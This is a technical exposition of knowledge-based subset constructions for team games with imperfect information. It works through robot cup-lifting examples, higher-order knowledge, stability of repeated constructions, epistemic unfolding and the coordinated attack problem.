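The single-agent method does not work if we compute a strategy for each robot separately and treat the other robot as part of Nature. Suppose robot 0 sees that the grip is good. If it lifts, robot 1 might squeeze, and if it squeezes, robot 1 might lift. The acid spills in both cases. The backward computation therefore never adds {good} to robot 0's winning set and finds no guaranteed strategy for robot 0. The same happens for robot 1.

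Yet the pair can always win, for example if both robots grab, squeeze once and then lift. The mistake was to prepare robot 0 for every possible behaviour of robot 1, even though the designer also decides what robot 1 does. A team has a guaranteed joint strategy if one agent can force success against every behaviour of its teammates, but it may or may not have one if no agent can.

A designer can make the shortcut less pessimistic by first fixing some agents' strategies. Malmström (2023), in *Simplifying multi-agent games with imperfect information against nature using predetermined strategies*, studies this approach, treating the agents with fixed strategies as part of Nature. The remaining agents then have to cope only with what those strategies can produce. If this fails, the remaining agents cannot complete those particular strategies, but another choice of fixed strategies might still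 work.

### The multi-agent subset construction

To keep all the strategies available, Gurov and colleagues extend the subset construction to teams. Their *multi-agent knowledge-based subset construction* (MKBSC) works in four steps, computing each agent's knowledge separately and then combining the results.

The first is *projection*, which extracts one agent's view of the game. For agent i, the projection is G|ᵢ = (Loc, l₀, Actᵢ, Δᵢ, Obsᵢ), where Actᵢ and Obsᵢ are the agent's own actions and observations. Its transitions are

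(l, aᵢ, l′) ∈ Δᵢ exactly when (l, a, l′) ∈ Δ for some joint action a in which agent i does aᵢ.

In robot 0's projection, robot 1 may take any action, so lifting in the good state can lead to either win or lose. This is the right assumption for working out what robot 0 can infer, since robot 0 neither sees robot 1's actions nor knows its strategy. *Qualitative Concurrent Stochastic Games with Imperfect Information* (Gripon and Serre, 2009) uses the same kind of update for a player whose opponent makes hidden moves. The assumption would be a mistake only if the designer also used it to decide what the team can achieve.

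*Expansion* applies the single-agent construction to each projection. The possible knowledge states Sᵢ of agent i are the non-empty sets of states that fit inside one of its observations. An action aᵢ leads from Sᵢ to

Sᵢ′ = {l′ ∈ oᵢ : (l, aᵢ, l′) ∈ Δᵢ for some l ∈ Sᵢ}

for each observation oᵢ that makes this set non-empty. Robot 0 sees the exact state, so it has 5 possible knowledge states, each with one member. Robot 1 has 6, because it can also be in {bad, good}.

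*Composition* pairs the robots' knowledge states and lets both robots move at once. A *joint knowledge state* (S₀, S₁) lists what each robot knows, and there are 5 × 6 = 30 possible pairs. The true state has to be in both sets, so the construction removes every pair for which S₀ ∩ S₁ is empty, such as one where robot 0 knows that the grip is bad and robot 1 knows that it is good. This leaves 7 pairs, but the team can never reach ({bad}, {bad}) because robot 1 has no way to learn that the grip is bad.

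The construction also removes transitions that nothing in the original game supports. It keeps a transition from (S₀, S₁) to (S₀′, S₁′) under joint action a only if

(l, a, l′) ∈ Δ for some l ∈ S₀ ∩ S₁ and some l′ ∈ S₀′ ∩ S₁′.

Suppose both robots know that the grip is good, and both lift. In each robot's own expansion, lifting might lead to lose, because the other robot might have squeezed. Without pruning, the combined game would have a transition to ({lose}, {lose}). The construction deletes that transition because the original game cannot move from good to lose when both robots lift. Pruning thus removes losses that seem possible only because each robot's expansion treats its teammate as Nature.

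The final step, *partition*, specifies what each agent observes in the expanded game. Two joint knowledge states look alike to agent i exactly when agent i's own part is the same in both. The six reachable joint knowledge states and the moves between them are:

| Robot 0 knows | Robot 1 knows | Both squeeze | Both lift | One squeezes and one lifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {start} | {start} | not available | not available | not available |
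| {bad} | {bad, good} | ({good}, {good}) | ({lose}, {lose}) | ({lose}, {lose}) |
| {good} | {bad, good} | ({good}, {good}) | ({win}, {win}) | ({lose}, {lose}) |
| {good} | {good} | ({good}, {good}) | ({win}, {win}) | ({lose}, {lose}) |
| {win} | {win} | game over | game over | game over |
| {lose} | {lose} | game over | game over | game over |

In the first row both robots grab, and Nature moves the game to the second or third row. This construction leaves some uncertainty, unlike the single-agent one. Robot 0 can't distinguish the third and fourth rows, since it knows {good} in both, and robot 1 can't distinguish the second and third.

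### What first-order knowledge can achieve

The designer now searches the expanded game for memoryless strategies. Each one assigns an action to each of an agent's knowledge states. In the original game, it is therefore a *first-order knowledge-based strategy*, in which the agent acts on what it knows about the state of the world and ignores what its teammates know.

After the grab, each robot can be in two knowledge states before the game ends. Robot 0 needs an action for {bad} and one for {good}, while robot 1 needs an action for {bad, good} and one for {good}. Two actions are available in each state, so each robot has 4 strategies and the pair has 16 joint strategies.

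Suppose first that the team only has to reach the good state. It can do so if robot 0 squeezes when it knows {bad} and robot 1 squeezes when it knows {bad, good}. If the first grip is good, the team has already succeeded, and if it is bad, one joint squeeze fixes it. The robots' actions when they know {good} don't matter for this goal, so 4 of the 16 joint strategies are guaranteed to work. Only robot 0 can tell at once that a first grip is good, but the paper's definition of an observable goal requires only one observer.

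None of the 16 is guaranteed to reach win. Robot 1 has to squeeze when it knows {bad, good}, because lifting would spill the acid if the grip is bad. If the first grip is good, robot 0 therefore has to squeeze too. Robot 0 knows {good} at that point, so a first-order strategy makes it squeeze every time it knows {good}. After the joint squeeze, robot 1 also knows {good}. If robot 1 then lifts, the acid spills because robot 0 is still squeezing, and if it squeezes, the two robots squeeze forever.

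Robot 0 already knows everything about the grip, so a better grip sensor wouldn't help. Robot 0 would have to know whether robot 1 knows that the grip is good, and a second round of the construction adds that kind of knowledge.

### When a strategy carries over

The expanded game is useful only if its answers apply to the original game, and comparing the two requires a goal that is defined in both. A joint knowledge state is a goal state in the expanded game if at least one agent's knowledge state lies entirely within one of that agent's goal observations, which means that agent knows the team has reached the goal.

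Gurov and colleagues prove two transfer theorems for observable reachability goals, and their proofs also cover observable safety goals:

- If the expanded game has a guaranteed joint strategy, so does the original game.
- If the original game has a guaranteed joint strategy, so does the expanded game, provided that the team has perfect distributed knowledge.

In both theorems, the agents may use perfect recall. The first holds because every play of the original game has a matching play in the expanded game. Each agent keeps track of its own actions and observations, works out its knowledge state from them, and does what the expanded game's strategy prescribes. If every play of the expanded game reaches the goal, so does every play of the original game. A designer who finds a winning joint strategy in the expanded game can therefore always use it in the original.

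For the second theorem, each agent replaces its knowledge state with the observation that contains it and follows its strategy from the original game. This works if every play of the expanded game also matches a play of the original, but the expanded game sometimes contains *spurious* plays, which could never happen in the original.

*Perfect distributed knowledge* rules these out by requiring that S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ contain exactly one state in every joint knowledge state that the expanded game can reach. Combining the agents' knowledge states then always identifies the true state. The cup game satisfies this condition because robot 0 always knows the state. More generally, a team satisfies it if, for every two different states, at least one agent can tell them apart. Dec-POMDP researchers call the condition "joint observability", among other names, and call a model that satisfies it a decentralised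 Markov decision process, or Dec-MDP.

### How a spurious play hides a winning strategy

Gurov and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a game that has four states, numbered 0 to 3. The goal is to reach state 3, and the team wins easily if agent 1 always does a and agent 2 always does b. Both agents can recognise states 0 and 3, but neither can tell 1 from 2. The following transitions produce the behaviour they describe:

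| From | Joint action | To |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (a, b) | 1 |
| 0 | any other | 2 |
| 1 | any | 3 |
| 2 | any | 0 |

If the agents do (a, b) throughout, the only possible play is 0, 1, 3, so they win in two steps. But after the first step, agent 1 knows that it did a but not what agent 2 did. The state is 1 if agent 2 did b, or 2 if agent 2 did a, so agent 1's knowledge state is {1, 2}. By the same reasoning, agent 2's knowledge state is also {1, 2}.

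The joint knowledge state is now ({1, 2}, {1, 2}), and the two sets share both states. Because the original game has a transition from 2 to 0, the expanded game lets Nature move back to ({0}, {0}). Nature can repeat this forever, so the strategy that wins the original game fails in the expanded one. Every other joint action in state 0 actually leads to state 2, so with these transitions the expanded game has no guaranteed joint strategy, even for agents with perfect recall, although the original game has a two-step solution.

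The play is spurious because (a, b) never leads from 0 to 2. Each agent has to allow for state 2 because it doesn't know what the other did. Agent 1 thinks agent 2 may have done a, while agent 2 thinks agent 1 may have done b, and these reasons contradict each other. If the agents told each other their actions, they would know that the state is 1. The sets {1, 2} and {1, 2} no longer include the actions, so they aren't enough to rule out state 2.

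The designer can restore it by adding the same all-seeing dummy agent that makes every goal observable. After (a, b), the dummy's knowledge state is {1}, so the intersection is also {1}, and pruning removes the transition back to 0. Any game with this dummy has perfect distributed knowledge, so a designer whose model lacks it has reason to add the dummy before searching for a strategy, although doing so can increase the number of joint knowledge states.

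The spurious play also disappears if the agents can see each other's actions. Gurov and colleagues adapt the construction for such teams by keeping the full joint action in each projection, instead of only one agent's part, and combining transitions in the composition only if they have the same joint action. In the four-state game, both agents then know after the first step whether the state is 1 or 2, and the expanded game has the same shape as the original.

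### Turning the result into controllers

A winning strategy in the expanded game refers to knowledge states, so the robots need a way to keep track of them. One option is to give each robot a finite-memory strategy, or *controller*, whose memory states are its possible knowledge states. If αᵢ(Sᵢ) is the action that the strategy prescribes in Sᵢ, the controller moves to a new memory state after observation o by the rule

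τᵢ(Sᵢ, o) = {l′ ∈ o : (l, αᵢ(Sᵢ), l′) ∈ Δᵢ for some l ∈ Sᵢ}.

This is the same update as in the expansion step, with the robot's action filled in from its strategy. The designer can then delete the memory states that the robot never reaches and replace the remaining sets with arbitrary labels. Suppose robot 1 only has to help reach a good grip, and squeezes whether it knows {bad, good} or {good}. Its controller has three memory states, and the robot grabs in the first and squeezes in the other two. The designer could also merge the last two, since the robot does the same thing in both from then on.

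Alternatively, the robot can store the game and a table of actions, and compute its knowledge state during play. Gurov and colleagues prove that this produces exactly the same plays as the controller. A small controller suits a robot with little computing power, but an engineer can't tell from its labels why the robot acts as it does. The strategy is easier to explain with knowledge states, which show the engineer that robot 1 squeezes because it still considers a bad grip possible.

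With perfect distributed knowledge, a first-order knowledge-based joint strategy wins the original game exactly when the corresponding memoryless joint strategy wins the expanded game. Searching all memoryless joint strategies in the expanded game will therefore find a first-order solution if one exists. If the search finds none, the team may still have a solution that uses more memory, as it does in the cup game. The designer cannot search all perfect-recall strategies instead, because no algorithm can do that for every game.

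### Searching for strategies that fit together

Gurov and colleagues sketch a search that uses the individual expansions to narrow down the candidates:

1. For each agent, find a memoryless strategy in its own expansion that reaches a possible goal state in at least one play.
2. Test the strategies together in the expanded game. If they fail, go back and try a different combination.

The first step requires only one successful play, because requiring success in every play would again treat the teammates as Nature. A program can find such strategies by working backwards from the goal as before, but it now adds a knowledge state if *some* transition from it leads into the set. A strategy that cannot reach the goal even with ideal help and luck cannot be part of a winning joint strategy, so the program can discard it without testing it against every teammate.

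In the second step, the program follows each play in the expanded game until the play either reaches the goal or returns to a joint knowledge state it has already visited. If a play returns to such a state, the joint strategy fails, because the agents are memoryless and Nature can repeat the loop forever. The test always ends because there are finitely many joint knowledge states.

In the cup game with win as the goal, the first step reduces the 16 joint strategies to 6. Robot 0 can reach win only if it lifts when it knows {good}, which leaves 2 of its 4 strategies. Robot 1 loses only the strategy of squeezing in both knowledge states, which leaves 3 of its 4. All 6 combinations then fail the test. If robot 1 lifts when it knows {bad, good}, a bad first grip leads to a spill, and if it squeezes, a good first grip leads to a spill because robot 0 lifts straight away.

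The savings depend on the goal. If the team only has to reach the good state, a lucky grab can succeed whatever the robots plan to do next, so the first step eliminates nothing and the program may have to test all 16. This can be a serious problem in larger games, since two robots with 20 knowledge states each and two actions in each state have 2⁴⁰ joint strategies, or about a trillion. In their 2021 summary, Gurov and colleagues left evaluating the method's practical usefulness to future work, so their theorems establish what the search can find but not how quickly it works on realistic problems.

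The expanded game can also be too large. Projection keeps the number of states the same, expansion can increase it exponentially, and composition multiplies the agents' results together. This gives an upper bound of order 2^(|Loc| · |Agt|), where |Loc| is the number of states and |Agt| the number of agents. For the cup game the bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, although the team can reach only 6 joint knowledge states. With 20 states and three agents, it is over a quintillion.

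Good sensors keep the game much smaller than this. All the states in a knowledge state must produce the same observation, so a robot that cannot tell any of 20 states apart has 2²⁰ − 1 possible knowledge states, or over a million. If its sensors divide the same 20 states into ten pairs, it has at most 3 for each pair, or 30 in total. When the expanded game is too large to build, the designer can check whether a slightly better sensor would make it small enough.

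Jacobsson and Nylén have published a Python library that carries out the construction. The user lists the states, the initial state, each agent's actions, the transitions and each agent's observations. Their example has three states, 0, 1 and 2, and two players who each choose w or p. The state stays the same if they choose the same action. Otherwise it moves one step forward or backward in the cycle 0, 1, 2, depending on who chose w. Player 0 cannot tell state 0 from state 1, and player 1 cannot tell state 0 from state 2. Since no two states look alike to both players, the team has perfect distributed knowledge.

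The Python library can also extract one player's projection, draw the expanded game and check whether two games have the same shape. Users must search for strategies themselves, and if they find no first-order solution, they can apply the construction again to the expanded game with one more command. AlfredAn's *mkbsc-rs* is an implementation that includes strategy synthesis.

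## Adding knowledge about the other agents' knowledge

No first-order strategy wins the cup game, because under such a strategy robot 0's action cannot depend on whether robot 1 knows that the grip is good. Each state of the expanded game lists what both robots know, but robot 0 observes only its own entry. The expanded game is therefore another team game with imperfect information, and the designer can apply the subset construction again. The second application computes what each robot can infer about its teammate's knowledge. Gurov and colleagues trace the idea and the cup game to Lundberg's 2017 thesis *Collaboration in Multi-Agent Games*.

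### A second round in the cup game

Between the grab and the end of the game, the team can be in three joint knowledge states. The second round is easier to follow if they have names:

| Name | Robot 0 knows | Robot 1 knows |
|---|---|---|
| fumbled | {bad} | {bad, good} |
| lucky | {good} | {bad, good} |
| sure | {good} | {good} |

The first round tracked sets of grips, and the second tracks sets of these named states. If robot 0 sees a good grip after the grab, it considers only "lucky" possible, because no grab leads straight to "sure". If both robots then squeeze, the game moves to "sure". If robot 0 squeezes but robot 1 lifts, the acid spills and robot 0 notices. So if robot 0 squeezes and nothing spills, it considers only "sure" possible. It can then tell that robot 1 squeezed and now knows the grip is good, even though robot 0 didn't see the squeeze or know robot 1's strategy.

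Robot 1 has less information. After the grab, it considers both "fumbled" and "lucky" possible, and after a squeeze without a spill, it considers only "sure" possible.

A *second-order knowledge-based strategy* assigns an action to each of these sets. Gurov and colleagues give the following winning pair:

| Robot | Considers possible | In words | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {start} | the game has just begun | grab |
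| 0 | {fumbled} | the grip is bad and robot 1 can't tell | squeeze |
| 0 | {lucky} | the grip is good but robot 1 can't tell | squeeze |
| 0 | {sure} | the grip is good and robot 1 knows it | lift |
| 1 | {start} | the game has just begun | grab |
| 1 | {fumbled, lucky} | the grip is bad or good, and robot 0 knows which | squeeze |
| 1 | {sure} | the grip is good and robot 0 knows it | lift |

Suppose Nature picks a good grip. Robot 0 could lift safely if it were alone, but it considers only "lucky" possible, so it squeezes. Robot 1 also squeezes, because the grip might be bad. Nothing spills, both robots now consider only "sure" possible, and they lift together. If the first grip is bad, they make the same moves, and the squeeze repairs it.

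This is the only second-order joint strategy that wins. After the grab, robot 0 chooses between squeezing and lifting at each of three sets, and robot 1 at each of two, which makes 8 × 4 = 32 joint strategies. Robot 1 has to squeeze at {fumbled, lucky}, since lifting a bad grip spills the acid. Robot 0 then has to squeeze at {fumbled} and {lucky} to match it. At {sure} both have to lift, because otherwise they either spill the acid or squeeze forever.

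### Knowledge trees and how to update them

Each further round adds one order. A second-order knowledge state is a set of joint knowledge states, a third-order one is a set of lists with one second-order state per agent, and so on. Each order has finitely many states, so a search through them always ends, but the number can be very large. The cup game has at most 1,024 joint knowledge states, and so at most 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of them, a number with 309 digits. Robot 0 can reach only 6 of these sets, and robot 1 only 5.

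Nested sets are hard to read. For two agents, Gurov and colleagues draw them as *knowledge trees*. The root is the set of states that the agent considers possible, and each branch is something its teammate might know. This is robot 1's second-order tree just after the grab:

- Robot 1 considers {bad, good} possible.
  - Robot 0 may know {bad}.
  - Robot 0 may know {good}.

Robot 1 doesn't know whether the grip is good or bad, but on every branch of robot 1's tree, robot 0 does. Robot 0's tree after a good grab has the root {good} and a single branch, on which robot 1 considers {bad, good} possible. A third-order tree adds another level, so each of the two branches in robot 1's tree would gain a branch showing that robot 0 knows that robot 1 considers {bad, good} possible.

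Handberg and Rostami (2019), in *Epistemic Structures for Strategic Reasoning in Multi-Player Games*, developed similar "e-trees" to show what each player knows after any number of rounds. They concluded that the trees are an intuitive way to understand how a team finds its strategy. Gurov and colleagues also expect trees to help explain computed strategies to people.

An agent can update its tree during play without storing the expanded game. Write Uᵢᵏ for agent i's update at order k, with U¹ the ordinary update of a set of states. Then

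Uᵢᵏ⁺¹(S, aᵢ, oᵢ) = {(U₁ᵏ(T₁, a₁, o₁), …, Uₙᵏ(Tₙ, aₙ, oₙ)) : T ∈ S},

where the other agents' actions and observations range over everything compatible with agent i's own action aᵢ and observation oᵢ. The agent goes through every joint knowledge state T that it considers possible, tries out everything its teammates might have done and seen, and updates everyone's lower-order knowledge accordingly. It then discards any result in which the agents' knowledge is contradictory.

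Suppose robot 1 is at {fumbled, lucky}, squeezes, and sees no change. If the start was "fumbled", robot 0 could have squeezed or lifted, but lifting would have spilled the acid, so it must have squeezed. Robot 0 now knows {good}, and robot 1's own set shrinks to {good}. Together, these make "sure". Starting from "lucky" also leads to "sure", so the update gives {sure}.

Knowledge trees resemble the more detailed *k-trees* that van der Meyden introduced in 1998. A k-tree attaches each branch to one state in the parent set. Suppose an agent considers states 1 and 2 possible, and its teammate would consider {1, 2} possible in state 1 and {2, 3} possible in state 2. A k-tree records which set belongs to which state. A knowledge tree has the same two branches, but the branch {1, 2} could belong to state 1 or state 2. With perfect distributed knowledge, this ambiguity doesn't arise because a root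 and its branch have exactly one state in common.

### Why a higher order never hurts and may not help

An agent that tracks second-order knowledge can still follow any first-order strategy by looking only at the root of its tree. The same holds at every order, so a team that gains orders of knowledge can still do everything it could before. Gurov and colleagues argue that the extra orders help most when the agents see little. If every agent always sees the exact state, there is no knowledge to add, and even the first round returns a game of the same shape as the original.

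Adding another order of knowledge does not always help. In the cup game, first-order strategies are enough to reach a good grip, so the second order adds nothing for that goal. Lifting the cup requires second-order strategies, but the third order adds nothing further.

Only the first round of the construction can introduce spurious plays that hide a winning strategy. If two joint knowledge states look alike to every agent, every agent's entry is the same in both, so they are the same state. From the second round on, the agents' combined knowledge therefore always identifies a single state of the previous game, and perfect distributed knowledge holds automatically. However, if the first expanded game has no guaranteed joint strategy even with perfect recall, no later expanded game has one either.

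### When another round adds nothing

In the cup game, a third round of the construction produces a game of the same shape as the second. The trees inside the states are deeper, but if we ignore the labels, the two games have the same states, moves and observations. Gurov and colleagues call such a game *stable*. The construction depends only on a game's shape, so once two successive rounds produce the same shape, all later rounds do too.

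To decide when to stop expanding the game, a program has to compare the observations as well as the states and moves. In the cup example, the first and second expanded games have the same six reachable states and the same moves between them. The only difference is that robot 0 confuses "lucky" with "sure" in the first game but not in the second. A program that compared only the states and moves would stop one round too early and miss the winning strategy.

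Because each order includes the strategies of the lower ones, a single search of the stable game covers all orders. The program can keep applying the construction until the game is stable, then look for a winning memoryless joint strategy. It can build the whole expanded game each time, or use the update rule to explore only the part the team can reach. Both methods give the same answer.

### Games that keep growing

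Some games never become stable. Suppose two robots watch a beacon that flashes once per step, alternating between them and starting with robot 0. Nature may break the beacon at any step, after which it stays dark forever. Each robot sees only the flashes aimed at it. The game has four states: start, flash to robot 0, flash to robot 1, and broken.

When the beacon breaks, the robot due the next flash knows at once. One step later the other robot misses a flash and knows too, but it can't tell whether the beacon broke before or after its teammate's last turn, so it doesn't know whether its teammate knows. Another step settles that question but leaves one about the next order of knowledge. Each step without a flash adds roughly one order, and each round of the construction can record only one more. The first expanded game has 6 reachable states and the second has 9. The growth never ends, because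 if the beacon broke long enough ago, the robots always have knowledge of a higher order than the latest game records.

Johansson and Bergmark (2022), in *Investigation on stability of Knowledge Based Subset Construction in Multi-Agent Games*, looked for patterns in which games behave like this by experiment. Using their code, *Multiplayer Knowledge Based Subset Construction Fork*, they applied the construction to randomly generated games and labeled each one stable or divergent. They then removed components from the divergent games one by one until everything left was necessary for the growth. The games that remained were generally quite small. The code comes with a sample of five random games.

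Johansson and Bergmark report three findings:

- A game can diverge only if it contains a cycle, which confirms earlier work. Without one, a play has a limited number of steps, so there are only so many histories for the agents to know anything about. A cycle isn't sufficient, though. The cup game has one, because the robots can squeeze a good grip again and again, and it still becomes stable.
- Divergence doesn't require overlapping observations. The beacon game has them, since the broken state looks dark to both robots while each flash looks dark to only one. But the thesis gives counterexamples that diverge without any overlap.
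- Games with what the thesis calls "well formed" observations become stable within one round.

Two matching rounds prove that a game is stable, but growth over many rounds doesn't by itself prove that the growth will continue, so the "divergent" label is less certain. From their experiments, Johansson and Bergmark came to believe, but did not prove, that no structural conditions can properly separate the divergent games from the rest. Gurov and colleagues list two open questions: which conditions are necessary and sufficient for stability, and what it means for a team when its game never becomes stable. In practice, a designer should set a limit on the number of rounds before starting.

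### What a failed search proves

Suppose the program has tried every memoryless joint strategy in the game from round k, and none reaches an observable goal. What this rules out depends on two other facts:

| Perfect distributed knowledge after round 1? | Is the round-k game stable? | What the failure rules out |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | winning knowledge-based joint strategies of order k or lower |
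| yes | yes | winning knowledge-based joint strategies of any order |
| no | either | nothing for certain, because a spurious play may have hidden a winner |

Even the strongest of these results leaves open whether some other finite-memory strategy wins. Gurov and colleagues show this with a second cup, which the robots must turn the right way round before lifting it. The following moves fit their description. Both robots wait at first, while Nature decides which way the cup faces. Only robot 0 can see which way that is.

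| Cup faces | Robot 0 spins, robot 1 waits | Both wait | Both lift | Only one lifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong way | right way | wrong way | lose | lose |
| right way | wrong way | right way | win | lose |

After the first wait, robot 1 considers {wrong way, right way} possible. If it waits again, its knowledge state is still {wrong way, right way}, because it can't tell whether robot 0 turned the cup or left it facing the wrong way. A missed spin has no effect that robot 1 can see, whereas a missed squeeze on the first cup would have spilled the acid, so the absence of a spill was informative.

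Robot 1 never learns anything and robot 0 already sees everything, so the expanded game has the same structure as the original. The game is stable from the start, and a search for memoryless strategies covers every order of knowledge. Robot 0 has three actions for each of the two ways the cup can face, and robot 1 has two actions for its single observation, which makes 3² × 2 = 18 joint strategies. None of them wins, because if robot 1 always waits, nobody lifts the cup properly, and if it always lifts, the team loses whenever the cup starts the wrong way round.

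Yet the team has an easy solution. After the first wait, robot 1 waits once more while robot 0 turns the cup if necessary, and then both lift. Each robot only has to remember whether the extra step has passed.

The construction doesn't find this solution because its update rule allows for everything robot 0 could have done, including actions the plan forbids. If robot 1 used robot 0's strategy in its update, its knowledge state would shrink to {right way} after the second wait. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that telling agents each other's strategies never changes whether a guaranteed joint strategy exists. That result applies to strategies that can use the whole history, from which robot 1 can count the steps. With a knowledge-based strategy of the kind considered here, the robot can't count steps unless the passing of time changes what it knows.

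### Whether the first cup needs second-order knowledge

Gurov and colleagues' claim that the team needs at least second-order knowledge in the first cup game holds for knowledge-based strategies. Robots that can count don't need that knowledge, because the timetable "grab, squeeze, lift" always wins, and robot 0 doesn't have to look at its grip sensor to follow it.

The winning second-order strategy makes these three moves in every play. Robot 0 distinguishes "lucky" from "sure" only to tell whether the joint squeeze has happened yet. So the team needs a small amount of memory, and nested knowledge is one way to organise it. Searching through timetables would have taken less work here. Each robot has two actions at each of the two steps after the grab, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 joint timetables, half as many candidates.

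Counting isn't always a substitute for knowledge, however. Recall the single robot that sees a lamp, waits for the light to go out and then has to press the lamp's colour. Knowing how many steps have passed is no use to it, but its first-order knowledge state retains the colour. The three games compare as follows:

| Game | Step count only | Step count and current observation | Knowledge-based strategies |
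|---|---|---|---|
| squeeze and lift the cup | can win | can win | can win from the second order |
| turn and lift the cup | cannot win | can win | cannot win at any order |
| remember the lamp's colour | cannot win | cannot win | can win from the first order |

A designer whose knowledge-based search fails in a stable game should therefore try adding a step counter before giving up.

### Including the plan in what the agents know

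*A Perfect-Information Construction for Coordination in Games* (Berwanger, Kaiser and Puchala, 2011) takes a different approach, the *epistemic unfolding*, which does use the plan. At each step it keeps a diagram of every history that could have occurred under the plan so far. A link joins two histories if some agent can't tell them apart. A single planner then chooses every agent's action in every history, but each agent must act the same way in histories it can't tell apart. Nature's possible responses produce the next diagram. If that diagram splits into parts with no links between them, Nature chooses one part and play continues from there.

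The planner always sees the whole diagram, so the new game has perfect information. Berwanger and colleagues prove that the planner can guarantee success in the new game exactly when the team can in the original game. Their theorem doesn't require perfect distributed knowledge.

The unfolding solves the problem of the cup that must be turned. After the first wait, the diagram contains two histories, one for each way the cup may face, joined by a link for robot 1. The planner has robot 0 spin the cup if it faces the wrong way and wait otherwise, while robot 1 waits in both histories. The next diagram also has two linked histories, but the cup now faces the right way in both, so the planner can tell both robots to lift.

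The drawback is that if a game can go on forever, its unfolding is infinite and the diagrams may grow at every step. Berwanger and colleagues therefore shrink each diagram to its *core*, the smallest diagram that preserves its states and links in a certain sense. For example, the two histories in which the cup faces the right way merge into one. Shrinking preserves winning strategies if the goal is observable, which here means that every agent can observe it. Gurov and colleagues require only that at least one agent can.

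After this reduction, the unfolding is sometimes finite even when repeated subset constructions are infinite. The beacon game needs only three diagrams: one for the start, one for the steps when robot 0 is due a flash, and one for the steps when robot 1 is. The last two show whether the beacon is working or broken, but not how long ago it broke.

Berwanger and colleagues prove that the reduced unfolding is always finite for *hierarchical* games, in which the agents can be ranked so that each can distinguish everything the next one can. Both cup games are hierarchical, since robot 0 sees the exact state. The general bound on the unfolding's size is a tower of exponentials with one level per agent. For two agents and five states, it is 2³², or over four billion diagrams, although the cup games need only a few. The student thesis *Investigating the Epistemic Unfolding of Multi-Player Games of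 Imperfect Information* presents a tool that builds and draws unfoldings. Its authors believed it was the first such tool.

For other games the reduced unfolding may be infinite, so a program that builds it may never stop. Berwanger and colleagues cite a two-player game, due to Arnold and Walukiewicz, in which a winning strategy must depend at every stage on the number of stages already played. No finite game with perfect information can represent that count. Each round of the subset construction always ends with a finite game, but the agents in it may still have imperfect information, and the search may miss a strategy that depends on the plan.

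## When a joint action requires common knowledge

In the cup game, the robots could lift together once each knew that the grip was good and that the other knew it too. Some other joint actions require common knowledge. For these, the agents can know that everyone knows a fact, to any finite depth, and still be unable to act on it safely.

### Games in which any disagreement loses

Berwanger and Mathew study such actions in *consensus games*, where all players choose from the same actions and lose at once if their choices differ. A winning joint strategy must therefore give them all the same action in every history that can occur.

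If two histories look alike to player 1, player 1 does the same thing in both. Player 2 has to match player 1, so player 2 also does the same thing in both, even if player 2 can tell them apart. If one of these histories looks like a third history to player 2, both players must take the same action there too. All histories linked by such a chain therefore get a single action, which has to be safe in every one of them.

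In Berwanger and Mathew's examples, two players each choose *in* or *out*. If both choose *in*, the game continues. If both choose *out*, they win if the game is in one particular state, the "out state", and lose otherwise. If we number the possible histories from 0, history 0 ends in a state where choosing *out* loses, and all the others end in the out state. Player 1 cannot tell history 0 from 1, or 2 from 3, and player 2 cannot tell 1 from 2.

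| Possible histories | Actual history | Player 1 considers possible | Player 2 considers possible | What the players lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | player 1 does not know that this is the out state |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 1, 2 | player 2 does not know that player 1 knows |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 3 | player 1 does not know that player 2 knows that player 1 knows |

With only histories 0 and 1, player 2 knows at history 1 that *out* would be the right move, but player 1 has to allow for history 0. With four histories, both players know at history 3 that they are in the *out* state, and each knows that both know it. They still cannot choose *out*, because they have to choose *in* at history 0. Player 1 cannot tell 0 from 1, so both choose *in* at 1. Player 2 cannot tell 1 from 2, so both choose *in* at 2, and by the same reasoning both choose *in* at 3.

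Berwanger and Mathew extend the series to any length. If the actual history is number 100, the sentence "this is the *out* state" remains true even with "everyone knows that" added in front of it 99 times, but choosing *out* is still unsafe. The players' best option is to choose *in* and keep playing.

Common knowledge is hard to reach even when finitely many repetitions of "everyone knows that" are enough to establish it. With histories 0 to 100, no chain needs more than 100 steps, so 100 repetitions would amount to common knowledge. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) makes a similar point about systems whose agents have finitely many states, where some finite number of repetitions is equivalent to common knowledge but just as hard to reach.

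### Strategies that only look up an action

The designer computes the strategies beforehand, and during play each player only looks up the action for what it has observed, so it may seem odd that knowledge about knowledge matters. Berwanger and Mathew raise this objection and concede that the finished strategies rely only on first-order knowledge.

But the lookup tables have the same problem. In the game with four histories, player 1's table has two entries, one for histories 0 and 1 and one for histories 2 and 3. Player 2's table has three: one for history 0, one for histories 1 and 2, and one for history 3. The entries that cover history 0 must be "in". Player 2's entry for histories 1 and 2 must then also be "in", to match player 1's at history 1. Player 1's entry for histories 2 and 3 must match that entry at history 2, and player 2's entry for history 3 must match player 1's. All five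 entries are therefore "in", without either player reasoning about what the other thinks.

A fact is common knowledge when no chain leads to a history where the fact is false. Halpern and Moses note that a processor can have knowledge in this sense without being aware of it or computing anything, so the limit applies to simple controllers as much as to people.

This also explains why second-order knowledge was enough in the cup game. After a joint squeeze without a spill, no chain leads to a bad grip, so the good grip is common knowledge. A joint plan can also break chains, because it excludes histories in which someone departs from the plan.

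### Two generals and a messenger

*Notes on data base operating systems* (Gray, 1978) introduced the best-known problem of this kind, the *coordinated attack problem*. In Halpern and Moses's version, two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, and a division that attacks alone loses. They have no initial plan to attack. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to make the trip and may get lost or be captured. On this particular night, every trip succeeds.

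General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A will not attack without knowing that it arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived. If it did not, A will not attack, so B cannot attack yet either. A can acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A does not know whether that message arrived.

Induction proves that no number of messages is enough. Suppose the generals could safely attack after k + 1 deliveries. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if it had not. The other general then has to attack in that case too, so k deliveries would have been enough. Repeating the argument reduces the number of deliveries needed to zero, but the generals do not attack if no message arrives.

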